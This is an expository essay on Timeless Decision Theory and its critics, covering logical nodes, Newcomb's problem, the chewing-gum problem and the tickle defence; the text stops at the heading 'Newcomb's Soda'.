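To illustrate the steps, suppose a drainage station has two pumps, each with its own controller. The controllers run the same program and read the same river gauge, but they can't communicate. A pump drains 1 unit of water an hour at low speed and 3 units at high speed. If both run at high speed, the power fails and they drain nothing. Each unit drained is worth 1 if it has rained in the hills and 0 if it hasn't. It rains there on 20% of days, and the gauge reads "high" on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Today it reads "high".

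Let L be the program's output for a high reading. Arrows run from the rain to the gauge, and from the gauge to the starting states of the two controllers. Each pump's speed depends on its controller's starting state and on L, just as each calculator's display depended on the machine's state and the product. The starting state includes the gauge reading, so conditioning on that state raises the chance of rain from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Setting L to "fast" makes both pumps run fast, which drains nothing and is worth 0. Setting L to "slow" drains 2 units, worth 0.69 × 2, or about 1.4. The program therefore outputs "slow".

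The rain is not downstream of L, so its probability is 69% for both options. The program can't learn anything about the rain from the pumps' speed, because the rain affects the pumps only through the gauge reading, which is already part of s. Someone who could see the pumps but not the gauge might learn something from it. If the gauge had read "low", the controllers would have run a different computation, which has its own logical node.

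Now suppose the program used CDT and set only its own pump's speed. It would need a probability q that the other pump runs fast. Running fast would then drain 4(1 − q) units on average and running slow 2 + 2q, so fast is better whenever q is below 1/3. A program that started with a low q would choose "fast", and since both controllers run it, both pumps would run fast and the power would fail. It might do better with a higher q, but q is an estimate of the output the program is about to produce.

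When the agent may be unsure whether another process belongs in its group, Yudkowsky adds a *gating variable*, which determines what that process computes. Suppose the second controller has the same program with probability r, and otherwise has an old version that always runs slow. Its speed depends on L only if the gating variable has the value "same program". Setting L to "fast" now drains 4(1 − r) units on average, and setting it to "slow" drains 2, so the program should choose "fast" if r is less than one half. The rule therefore requires only a probability that the copies match.

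### Three places to intervene

Pearl's method gives the consequences of setting a variable but doesn't determine which variable an agent sets when it chooses. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, approaches this question through an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose someone ate a piece of butter yesterday that nobody had ever heated. It seems true that if somebody had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted. In elementary logic, however, any "if" statement with a false first half is true, so it would be equally true that the butter would not have melted if heated. A causal graph avoids this result because surgery specifies what to alter and what to leave alone. Someone still has to translate the English sentence into a list of variables to set, and Salamon concedes that she has glossed over this step.

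For an agent's own options she finds at least three plausible translations. The agent could set its act. It could set its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its acts. Or it could set the output of the algorithm that the circuitry carries out, as in TDT. The choice affects what the agent does in Newcomb's problem and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants nothing but paper clips:

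| The agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma against Clippy |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its physical make-up | Takes only box B | Cooperates if its make-up physically causes Clippy to cooperate |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes only box B | Cooperates if Clippy is likely enough to run the same algorithm |

The lower two rows agree on Newcomb's problem because the predictor has scanned the agent's brain, so the agent's make-up is a physical cause of the prediction. They differ when two instantiations of an algorithm have no physical contact, as with the pumps. Neither controller's circuits affect the other's, so a controller that set only its own circuits would be left with the same uncertain q as one that set only its act.

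According to the discussion under Salamon's post, a single graph can contain all three variables, with an arrow from the algorithm's output to the agent's innards and another from the innards to the act. The three kinds of agent would then differ in where they cut the graph. Once an agent has taken account of what it knows, it has to treat the variable it sets as unrelated to everything that isn't downstream of it. An agent that cuts higher up the graph therefore treats more of the world as depending on its choice.

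A cut at the physical make-up can recommend something an agent can hardly achieve by deliberating, though it might seem to capture most of what TDT offers without any abstract variables. One commenter's variant of Newcomb's problem shows this. The predictor looks only at a coloured dot on the player's forehead. Until now, a red dot has always gone with a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot with a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has taken both boxes. The commenter concludes that all the theories discussed recommend two boxes, because a choice can't alter the dot. This is right for an agent that sets its act or its output. For an agent that sets its make-up, the answer depends on whether the defect produces the red dot, which the story doesn't specify. If it does, the best make-up to "choose" is a defective brain, since that comes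 with a million dollars. An agent can hardly give itself such a brain by deliberating, though it does produce its output that way.

Critics in the same discussion objected to abstract outputs. One compared them to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. A proposed alternative was to relate the processes in two heads directly, as one compares two similar plants without appealing to an ideal plant. The critics also pointed out that for some pairs of programs, nobody can establish whether they give the same results for the same inputs.

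Drescher's response to Yudkowsky's reply partly answers the first complaint. Drescher suggests starting from a particular physical agent and a particular physical act. The things that would be true "if-timelessly" the act occurred are the causal consequences of the output of the agent's computation, both in the agent and wherever else something approximately carries out that computation. He regards this as another way of expressing the same theory, with the advantage that it can be compared with CDT and EDT, which also start from a physical act. It doesn't address the second complaint, because one must still say which processes carry out the same computation.

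### Options that logic rules out

Once an agent's beliefs and decision procedure are completely specified, its decision is as fixed as the product of 678 and 987. The pump program can only output "slow", so the value U(fast) describes a world in which the program has an output it does not actually have. A statement about such a world is called a logical counterfactual. Deliberation always involves logical counterfactuals, because an agent has to evaluate all its options to compare them, and Yudkowsky observes that all but one are logically impossible.

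He doesn't think this makes deliberation incoherent, because the agent learns which option is possible only by finishing the comparison. A confident guess about its own choice doesn't count as knowledge, as long as the agent admits even a tiny chance that further thought will change the result. He can therefore criticise CDT for having the agent imagine worlds that he thinks it can already see are inconsistent, while admitting that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds too.

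An agent that doesn't yet know its own decision can still reach false conclusions about its options, as an example in the reply to Drescher shows. Option A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. The agent evaluates A7 and gets 7. Then it considers A6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best option, and I know of one worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step is valid, but A6 is worth 6. The agent has used its imagined choice as evidence about the values that would have led to it.

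Surgery on L blocks this inference by cutting the arrows into L, so setting L to A6 implies nothing about the comparison of utilities that normally determines L. Everything downstream of L still changes, including the acts of the agent's copies. Yudkowsky takes this to be why TDT has to be a causal theory, and suggests it may also be why choice involves counterfactuals at all.

The cut also prevents an endless regress. If the first controller predicted the second pump's speed by simulating the program, that simulation would have to simulate the program again, and so on. Under the rule, the controller instead evaluates "fast" by assuming that the program outputs "fast" and reading the second pump's speed from the graph. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the formula never has to call itself because it can assume its own output in this way.

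The agent still needs a justification for cutting links in the graph. In Pearl's method an intervention comes from outside the graph, but Yudkowsky notes that if the graph covered the whole universe, including the experimenters, nobody would be outside to intervene. He also thinks a theory is better if it treats the agent as a continuous part of the world. His answer is that conditioning on the starting state, s, can replace an outside position. Once the agent knows s, it can't learn more about the influences on its decision from any other fact about the outside world, and only the formula itself remains to determine the output.

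The answer works for physical influences. The pump program loses no information about the rain when it sets L, because s already contains everything the program could learn about the rain from its own output. But s also logically determines the output, as the digits of two numbers determine their product, so "this program, with this input, outputs 'fast'" is still a contradiction after the agent has conditioned on s. This causes no problem in the example because the graph has no variables for the steps of the program's computation, and nothing else in the station depends on those steps. If something did, such as a second program that proves theorems about the first one instead of running it, someone would have to decide which logical facts to keep and which to give up when L takes a value it can't have. Yudkowsky conceded in 2009 that he had no full account of such cases.

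Talk of "setting" an output can also suggest that the agent changes something, and Yudkowsky would like to ban the word "change" from decision theory. An egg changes if it is whole at seven and broken at eight, but the future has only one value, so it cannot change in this sense. He prefers to say that a decision *determines* an outcome, which he considers compatible with deterministic physics because the agent is part of the physics. For contrast, he imagines a world in which hidden machines force events to follow an alien author's novel, whatever the characters decide. The characters' choices would then make no difference to how things turn out, but as far as anyone knows, our world has no such machines.

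Many philosophers who take both boxes would object that he lets a decision determine the past as well as the future. On his usage, a decision determines whatever lies downstream of L, which can include a simulation that somebody ran yesterday. These philosophers would agree that a choice determines tomorrow's events through physics, but they can deny that it determines yesterday's simulation, because the arrow from L to the simulation represents an observer's uncertainty and not physical influence. The example of the alien author doesn't answer this objection. The case for treating arrows to past and future events alike has to come chiefly from how agents fare when they do so.

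### The missing algorithm

Yudkowsky postpones the formal version of his rule because he first wants to add "some significant extra steps", related to a proposal the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made in 1983. He thinks he can best justify them by working through a problem. The paper includes neither the steps nor the algorithm.

Jeffrey's proposal concerns *ratifiability*. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. *Back to ratificationism?* (Schwarz 2014) illustrates the need for something like this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A white box contains either a million dollars or one dollar, and a black box contains a much smaller sum. With even odds on the million, the white box is worth $500,000.50 on average, so standard versions of CDT recommend it. But if the agent chooses the white box, a predictor has almost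 certainly put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black box. Anyone who settles on the white box then has a reason to prefer the black one, so the white box is not ratifiable. In the early 1980s, adding a ratifiability requirement to CDT was a popular response to such cases.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he would have used the idea, and he cannot have meant to add the requirement unchanged, because one-boxing would fail it in Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes only box B, the box is almost certainly full, and by causal reasoning the agent would have got $1,000 more by taking both. One could instead compare the alternatives by setting L, but then the test makes no difference for an agent that knows its starting state completely. The agent learns nothing from its choice about anything that isn't downstream of L, so supposing that choice doesn't change the comparison.

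The test could therefore make a difference only for agents with incomplete knowledge of themselves, who might learn about their motives or biology from their own choices. In the reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky writes that an agent that cannot observe its own utility function falls outside the theory as formulated. Human beings often cannot observe theirs, so the missing steps may concern the agents the theory is meant to advise.

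Even with those steps, the rule would be only one part of a working agent. Altair notes that other parts have to infer the causal graph from observations, attach utilities to it, and identify the variables that stand for the agent and its possible acts. None of these tasks is unique to TDT, and CDT also needs a graph. But whoever draws the graph for TDT has more to get right, because a single missing arrow from L to another process can reverse the recommendation, as it would for the two pumps. In the published examples, a human author draws the arrows using a story that specifies which processes run the same computation.

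## Newcomb's problem in the extended graph

The arrows leading to box B in a graph of Newcomb's problem depend on how the Predictor makes its forecasts. The usual version of the problem doesn't specify this, so Yudkowsky describes a procedure that experimenters could carry out on Andy, the agent whose mind and surroundings can be copied exactly.

### Andy and his copy

Andy arrives at 7 a.m. The experimenters immediately copy him and his surroundings and run the copy through the whole experiment. The copy hears a recording say that box B already has its final contents and ask it to choose "only B" or "both". If the copy chooses "only B", the experimenters put $1,000,000 in Andy's box B. Otherwise they leave it empty. At 8 a.m. Andy hears the same recording and makes his own choice.

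Nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can affect what the experimenters did earlier, so the two-boxer's argument fully applies. But unless the hardware fails, the copy must make the same choice as Andy, just as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune must give the same answer. Yudkowsky also offers the procedure as an answer to philosophers who call Newcomb's problem logically impossible.

The graph has five variables: Andy's state at 7 a.m., the copy's choice, Andy's choice at 8 a.m., the contents of box B, and the logical node L, which stands for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to both choices, because both physical processes start from that state. Arrows also run from L to both choices, and from the copy's choice to the contents of box B. No arrow connects Andy's choice to those contents.

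So far the graph describes only beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 60% probability that Andy will take only box B should also give a 60% probability to the box being full, and so should Andy if he makes a rough guess about himself. To get a recommendation from the graph, we must also decide where to cut it. Under TDT, Andy sets L, and both his choice and the copy's change with it. Under CDT, he sets only his own choice at 8 a.m., cutting the arrows into it from L and from his earlier state. The copy's choice still depends on L, so the box has the same probability q of being full whichever option Andy takes.

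| What Andy sets | Chance that box B is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| L = "only B" | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| L = "both" | 0 | $1,000 |
| Own choice = "only B" | q | $1,000,000 · q |
| Own choice = "both" | q | $1,000,000 · q + $1,000 |

TDT favours one-boxing by $999,000, and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, although the graph is the same in all four rows.

### Predictors that make mistakes

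The Predictor could use short cuts instead of simulating Andy neuron by neuron, much as the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If Andy's room has green walls, for example, the Predictor might simulate a million Andys in rooms of every other colour, find that 999 in 1,000 take only box B, and predict with 99.9% confidence that the real one will too. If a short cut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own computation, it can share the node L.

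When the Predictor uses short cuts that only probably give the same answer as Andy's computation, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from L to the prediction and attaches a chance of error to it. The arrow points this way because a change in Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not the other way around. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and considers causal graphs a poor tool for representing uncertainty about how one mathematical claim bears on another. When the Predictor may or may not be running Andy's computation, he uses a gating variable, like the one for the second pump's program.

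He gives no numerical threshold for either case, but both follow from one inequality. Let g be the probability that box B is full if L is "only B", and h the probability that it is full if L is "both". With utility proportional to money, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000g and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000h + 1,000. A timeless agent therefore takes only box B when

g − h > 0.001

The first case is an arrow with error, where the Predictor is right with probability p whichever option Andy chooses. Then g = p and h = 1 − p, so the condition is 2p − 1 > 0.001, and one-boxing has the higher expected value when p > 0.5005. At p = 0.999, the expected value is $999,000 for one-boxing and $2,000 for two-boxing.

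With the gating variable, the Predictor runs Andy's computation with probability r, and otherwise fills box B with a probability f that doesn't depend on his choice. Then g = r + (1 − r)f and h = (1 − r)f, so g − h = r. Andy should take only box B if r is more than 0.1%, whatever f is. If the Predictor tosses a fair coin whenever it doesn't run his computation, then r = 0.1% makes it right 50.05% of the time, and the two thresholds coincide.

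The 50.05% cutoff dates back to at least Gardner (1974), *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that printed Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Of these readers, 89 would have taken only the second box and 37 both. Many of the one-boxers had calculated the cutoff from conditional probabilities, as an evidential agent would, and Nozick pointed out that it would change if utility were not proportional to money.

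For TDT, however, the Predictor's accuracy matters only if it comes from an arrow out of L. Suppose the Predictor looks up the player's home town, because nearly everyone from one town takes one box and nearly everyone from another takes both. It may be right 90% of the time, but setting L can't change where a player was born, so g = h and a timeless agent takes both boxes. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues on similar grounds that TDT's successor fails to recommend one-boxing in most instances of Newcomb's problem. How far this objection applies to TDT depends on how the Predictor works, which most versions of the problem don't specify.

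### One computation with two outputs

Yudkowsky doesn't rest his case on the payoffs alone. He also argues that causal agents reason from a contradiction. His example is Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and has had no trouble inferring from each player's choice what was in the box. Now Bob takes Andy's place. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Bob and his copy carry out the same computation.
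2. A computation has the same output wherever it runs.
3. Bob knows both of these facts when he chooses.
4. To evaluate one-boxing, Bob imagines that he takes only box B although his copy took both, so that the box is empty.
5. Bob therefore evaluates an option using a world that he can see is contradictory.
6. No agent should evaluate its options in that way.

Yudkowsky compares this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Before anyone had proved the theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Now that they have a proof, supposing it false leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. He thinks Bob is in the position of someone who has the proof. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) repeated the criticism under the heading "Impossible Interventions" when they replaced TDT with functional decision theory.

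A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, but Yudkowsky considers this excusable because the agent can't yet tell which of its options is impossible, whereas Bob can see the contradiction at once.

This difference is smaller than it looks. An agent that has read the argument for one-boxing can be nearly sure of its own choice, so the excuse depends on a slight chance that it will change its mind. But Bob can also point to a slight chance that a cosmic ray struck the hardware that ran his copy. The world he imagines is then very unlikely but not contradictory, so premise 3 no longer supports the conclusion. If the Predictor is right only 99% of the time, that world is not contradictory even without the cosmic ray.

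Yudkowsky's broader principle is that an agent should give little probability to worlds it knows are probably impossible. Bob would give almost no probability to a mismatch between any other player and that player's copy. But when he evaluates his own one-boxing, he gives a mismatch with his copy a probability of 1 − q, which is close to 1 if he expects to two-box. Under Yudkowsky's principle, a causal theorist still needs a reason for treating the two cases differently, and the graph alone does not provide one.

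### Trying the other option

Yudkowsky next appeals to a scientific virtue, claiming that only a timeless agent makes predictions it can test by trying a different action. Bob predicts that one-boxing would give him nothing, but if he tried it once out of curiosity, he would find a million dollars, because his copy would have been curious too. A timeless agent that tried two-boxing would find the $1,000 it had predicted.

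A causal theorist can object, as Yudkowsky himself notes, that this is the wrong experiment. In a proper test, some force unknown to the Predictor would press the button for Bob. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how one could in principle estimate the probabilities that CDT needs. An outsider finds agents who are similar enough and face the same problem, assigns each an act at random, and records the payoffs. The Predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments, so in Andy's experiment the coin would have to lie outside the surroundings that the experimenters copy.

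If this trial were run on players who would all have taken one box if left alone, box B would be full for every player. Those assigned "only B" would get $1,000,000, and those assigned "both" would get $1,001,000. Among players who would have taken both boxes, the payoffs would be $0 and $1,000. The difference is $1,000 in each group, as CDT predicts. CDT's predictions are therefore testable, and Yudkowsky's claim is false as it stands. Evidential predictions for Newcomb's problem would also pass his test of trying the other option. He has to turn to the chewing-gum problem for a case in which they fail it.

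Yudkowsky also writes in the same chapter that all three theories are "eternally unfalsifiable", which is closer to the truth. If Bob one-boxes out of curiosity and finds a million dollars, causal and timeless theorists will agree about what was in the box. They will still disagree about what he would have got by taking both boxes on that occasion, which is $1,001,000 according to CDT and $1,000 according to TDT. Yudkowsky complains that the causal theorist has changed predictions on learning of the experiment, and that a physicist would not be allowed to do this. The causal theorist can answer that the prediction always depended on q, and that Bob's curiosity is evidence about q.

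This dependence can cost a causal agent money. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and an agent sets its own q to 63%. A third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on box B being full, paying back $500 if it is. The agent calculates that the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it presses the third button. The Predictor has foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent gets $900 instead of the $1,000 it would have received without the bet. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal agent has to know its decision in advance to choose well. A causal theorist can accept this, since an agent that expects to take both boxes should set q near zero and refuse the bet.

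### The causal theorist's reply

Premise 4 is the weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument. When Bob sets his own act, he cuts the arrows leading into it. He is asking what would happen if his hand pressed "only B" for some reason other than his computation's output, such as somebody pushing it. In that case the computation has one output, "both", and the copy acts on it, but Bob's hand presses "only B" because the link between his computation and his hand has failed. This scenario is not contradictory, and Pearl's method treats every other intervention the same way.

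Bob can keep the same graph he used for a thousand games. Similarly, when doctors assign a drug by tossing a coin, they cut the arrow from the patient's health to the treatment but keep the same theory of the disease.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds an argument from ordinary English. Suppose the box in front of you is empty and nothing you do can affect its contents. What would you get if you took only that box? The natural answer is an empty box. If the predictor is very reliable, the question also has a "backtracking" reading, on which the predictor would have foreseen your choice and you would get a million. Schwarz accepts that this reading is possible but thinks defenders of one-boxing need an argument for preferring it. The average winnings of one-boxers aren't such an argument, because they don't determine what a sentence means. The economist William Bamberger made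 a related complaint in Gardner's column, writing that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs open to one person.

Nozick tried to show why the difference between evidence and influence matters with a case that has no predictor. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also gives people a scholarly bent. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice is evidence about who the man's father is but has no influence on it. The causal theorist says the same about the contents of box B. A timeless theorist can agree about the father and still one-box, because the graph has an arrow from L to the box but none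 from L to the man's parentage. This answers Nozick's demand for a difference between the cases, but only for someone who already accepts that arrows out of L matter for choice.

The causal theorist can also object that Andy's supposition is impossible. Bob supposes that a physical link fails, but Andy supposes that a computation has an output it mathematically cannot have. Schwarz argues, against functional decision theory, that there are no good models of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if Andy's computation returned "both", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The probabilities break down as well, because someone who makes the supposition stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which rule it out. Schwarz wonders why the theory doesn't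 use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box".

Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't show that CDT contradicts itself. Every theory that compares options has to break some connection that exists in the actual world, and CDT breaks the one between the computation and the hand. Yudkowsky can fairly say that Bob's choice will not come about in the way Bob imagines, because no one is going to push his hand. If Bob takes only box B, he will do so because his computation returned that answer, and his copy will have done the same. But the two sides disagreed from the start about whether an agent should choose by imagining a push or by imagining a different output. Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that agents who imagine a different output end up richer, which has long been disputed.

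### A prime number in the box

One variant of the problem seems designed to challenge anyone who treats the choice as determining the contents of the box. Box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a very large number. The player cannot test whether the number is prime, but gets a million dollars if it is. The Predictor wrote down a prime if and only if it expected the player to take only box B. Yudkowsky credits the variant to Gardner, but Gardner's column attributes it to Newcomb, who raised it as a difficulty for people who believe in backward causation, since they would have to explain how a choice could make a number prime.

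Nozick replied in the column that a believer in backward causation needn't think the choice affects whether a given number is prime, only which number the Predictor wrote down. The same reply works for TDT. An arrow runs from L to the prediction, and another from the prediction to the number on the slip, but none runs from L to the separate computation that determines whether a particular number is prime. A player who could test whether the number was prime would know what the box was worth before choosing, and would face a different problem.

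Yudkowsky could make more of this point. He agrees that nobody can change whether a number is prime, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either, though an agent does *determine* it. The two cases differ because Andy's deliberation produces the value of L, so it makes sense to say that he determines it, whereas his deliberation plays no part in making a number prime.

Yudkowsky argues that when people change the future, they change the "future-in-isolation" of some part of the world, which is how that part would develop if nothing outside disturbed it. A student who expects to fail and then starts to work changes the future in this sense. He also treats control as a relation between two parts of the world, and one part can control another even if physics fixes the behaviour of both. He asks why determinism bothers people about the future but not about the past, since people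 don't think this morning's choice of cereal was unfree just because it can't now be different.

These remarks undermine any argument for two-boxing that rests entirely on "you cannot change the contents", because in the same sense an agent can't change tomorrow either. They don't undermine Nozick's version, which doesn't use the word "change" and relies on whether the act *influences* the state. Andy's act at 8 a.m. influences how much money he takes home but not what is in the box, and replacing "change" with "determine" doesn't affect that distinction.

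### One-boxing with ordinary causes

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal theorist can reach one-boxing without any logical nodes. Spohn, a philosopher at Konstanz, had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he had come to think it "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

Standard causal graphs of the problem have a variable for the act but none for the decision behind it. Spohn adds one for the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Ellery Eells's similar 1982 graph had an unknown factor causing both the decision and the prediction. On that graph two-boxing is right, because an agent who knows its own state of mind learns nothing more about the prediction from its act. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause, with ordinary causal arrows running from it to the act and to the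 prediction. An agent choosing by causal effects should then decide to take one box. Removing the decision from this graph leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause that involves no backward causation.

Spohn finds the idea easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and by noon you will have no reason to drink it. But if you decide before midnight to drink it and refuse to reconsider, that decision causes both the reward and the drinking, and it is worth making. Spohn also imagines a case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer, but not through smoking. A rational person would then avoid the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

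In Newcomb's problem, Spohn's graph requires the decision to come before the prediction, although the player seems to decide only in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that the player was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this by deliberating. In the same way, people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it does look weak in Andy's case. If Andy only discovers at 8 a.m. a commitment he already had at 7, his deliberation gives him evidence about the box, and Eells's argument for taking both boxes applies again.

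TDT avoids this difficulty because L has no date. Andy needn't have decided anything by 7 a.m., as long as his copy runs the same computation that he carries out at 8. But TDT requires a supposition about an abstract output, which raises the problems that Schwarz describes, while Spohn's account requires only a supposition about a state of mind.

Newcomb's problem may not require a logical node. MacDermott and colleagues give the agent's decision rule its own variable, with one arrow to the act and another, through the Predictor's method, to the prediction. If the rule is set to one-boxing, the Predictor fills the box. All the arrows can represent physical causation, as they do for an agent that sets its own physical make-up.

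## The chewing-gum problem: a correlation that runs through a gene

An evidential agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing doesn't distinguish TDT from EDT. The two theories give different answers when an act is a sign of a harm it doesn't cause. Philosophers usually present such cases as medical stories. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 blog post, intuitions about Newcomb's problem are notoriously divided, and some philosophers have argued that intuitions are clearer in more realistic cases like these.

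Yudkowsky's story is about chewing gum. Researchers find that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50 far more often than people who don't. A second team then discovers that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and publishes these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Gum lowers the risk in both rows, and a test-tube experiment shows that saliva from chewing it can kill the bacteria that cause the abscesses. The researchers suspect that natural selection gave carriers of the gene, who are very prone to abscesses, a tendency to chew something that protects them. Chewers die more often only because so many of them have the gene. The question is whether someone who doesn't know if she has the gene should chew gum.

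Yudkowsky calls this Solomon's Problem, after a 1978 example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this are often overthrown, but only because uncharismatic kings tend both to do it and to provoke revolts. In a better-known variant, a lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoids both stories because smoking really causes cancer and stealing wives may well cause revolts. Readers who know this may judge the conclusion instead of the reasoning.

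### News and effects

In the story, 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers die of abscesses. These overall figures can't be right, because no mixture of 89% and 8% reaches 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% is as low as 10%. Suppose instead that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene, and that half the population chews. Someone who knows nothing else about herself then has a 50% chance of carrying it.

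| | Risk of death if she chews | Risk of death if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% | 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% |
| CDT | 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5% | 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55% |

A naive evidential agent abstains because chewing would be evidence that she carries the harmful gene. A causal agent cuts the arrow from the gene to the act, keeps her probability of carrying the gene at 50%, and chews. She would chew whatever the starting probability, since gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for carriers and three for everyone else.

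Altair puts the contrast in a general form, using a parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, that may make people fond of cats. Let s be the small benefit of adoring cats and B the large cost of the parasite's other symptoms. An evidential agent adores cats only if

s/B > p(symptoms | adores cats) − p(symptoms | doesn't adore cats)

For a causal agent the two probabilities are equal, so adoring cats is better whenever s is positive. Altair thinks EDT is wrong to set any such condition, because the agent's choice has no effect on whether it is infected.

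### A gene that selects a computation

The gum story has no predictor and no copies, so its graph does not obviously need a logical node. Yudkowsky finds a use for one by asking how the correlation could survive. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would start chewing once the second team published its table, and chewing would stop being a sign of the gene. If only some people had read the research, all of those readers would chew, whatever their genes. For chewing to remain a sign of the gene among informed people, the gene has to affect how they decide.

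Yudkowsky therefore imagines a world in which most people instinctively follow EDT (computation E) and avoid gum, while a mutation makes carriers of the gene decide in some other way (computation X) and chew. Two carriers, Mary and Norman, don't calculate exactly the same thing, since she asks what is best for Mary and he asks what is best for Norman. Yudkowsky treats them as running one computation because only the name differs. This is looser than his own definition of a computation, which requires all inputs to be fixed.

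The graph has five variables: the gene, the outputs of E and X, the act and the abscess. Arrows run from the gene, E and X to the act, and from the gene to the abscess. The death rates also require an arrow from the act to the abscess, although Yudkowsky writes at one point that gum and abscesses are independent once the gene is known. The act depends on its parents as follows:

act ← X if the gene is present, E if it is absent

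The gene is a gating variable, like the one for the second pump's program. It has no arrow into E or X because it determines which computation a brain carries out, not that computation's output. Similarly, someone who sets up a calculator can choose whether it multiplies 678 by 987 or by 988, but cannot choose either product.

Louie doesn't know which computation he runs, but he can use this graph to predict himself. If he learns that he will chew, he should conclude that he probably has the gene, as an evidential agent would. But setting a computation's output doesn't change who has the gene. If X had the output "avoid gum", the carriers' death rate would rise from 89% to 99%. If E had the output "chew", the rate for everyone else would fall from 11% to 8%. Louie therefore does better by chewing, whichever computation he runs. If X and E both had the output "avoid gum", nobody would chew,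 and abstaining would no longer be a sign that someone lacks the gene.

Yudkowsky also accuses the evidential agent of the mistake he found in Bob, the causal agent facing the two boxes. He says the agent imagines changing its own decision while every other carrier still chews, which gives one computation two outputs. This objection applies only to an agent that has already assumed it runs X. An agent that doesn't know which computation it runs can suppose, without contradiction, that it avoids gum and runs E, like everyone else who abstains.

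The rule is also hard to apply to Louie because a timeless agent conditions on the starting state of its own computation before choosing. If it knows that it follows TDT, it knows that it isn't running E. Only carriers in this population run anything other than E, so it can work out that it has the gene before it decides. It still chews, since an 89% death rate is better than 99%, but chewing is no longer bad news, and an evidential agent with the same knowledge would also chew.

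### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells turned this point into a general defence of EDT in 1984. If a gene leads people to chew by making them want to, an agent can notice the desire, or "tickle", before choosing. The desire already provides the evidence about the gene that chewing would have provided. The agent then compares 89% with 99%, or 8% with 11%, and chews in either case. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames, and someone who already wants grapes may as well eat them.

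Not every agent can observe its own motives, so Eells added a second stage, the meta-tickle defence. The agent makes a tentative choice, treats it as evidence about itself, reconsiders, and repeats this until the choice is stable. Yudkowsky objects that the process may never end, and notes that Eells's agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Most decision theorists at the time considered two-boxing rational, so they counted this in the defence's favour. Yudkowsky would like a version of EDT that chews gum and takes one box, but he sees no principled reason to use the defence in the gum problem and drop it in Newcomb's.

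His own example of the two calculators suggests a reason. An agent that knows its starting state completely can learn nothing more about its genes from its choice, because the gene affects the choice only through that state. It can still learn what a simulated copy chose, because it hasn't yet worked out the output that it shares with the copy. An evidential agent with this self-knowledge would chew gum and take one box, as a timeless agent does. Eells's agent takes both boxes because it becomes almost certain of its choice before making it, so the choice gives it no new evidence about the prediction either.

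People lack such complete knowledge of themselves, and defenders of abstaining reply that the tickle defence changes the problem. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay that supports evidential reasoning in these cases, argues that the gene in the original problem causes people to *choose* gum, and that a gene that causes an urge to choose it belongs to a different problem. On this view, an agent can get evidence that it lacks the gene only by not chewing.

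### Newcomb's Soda

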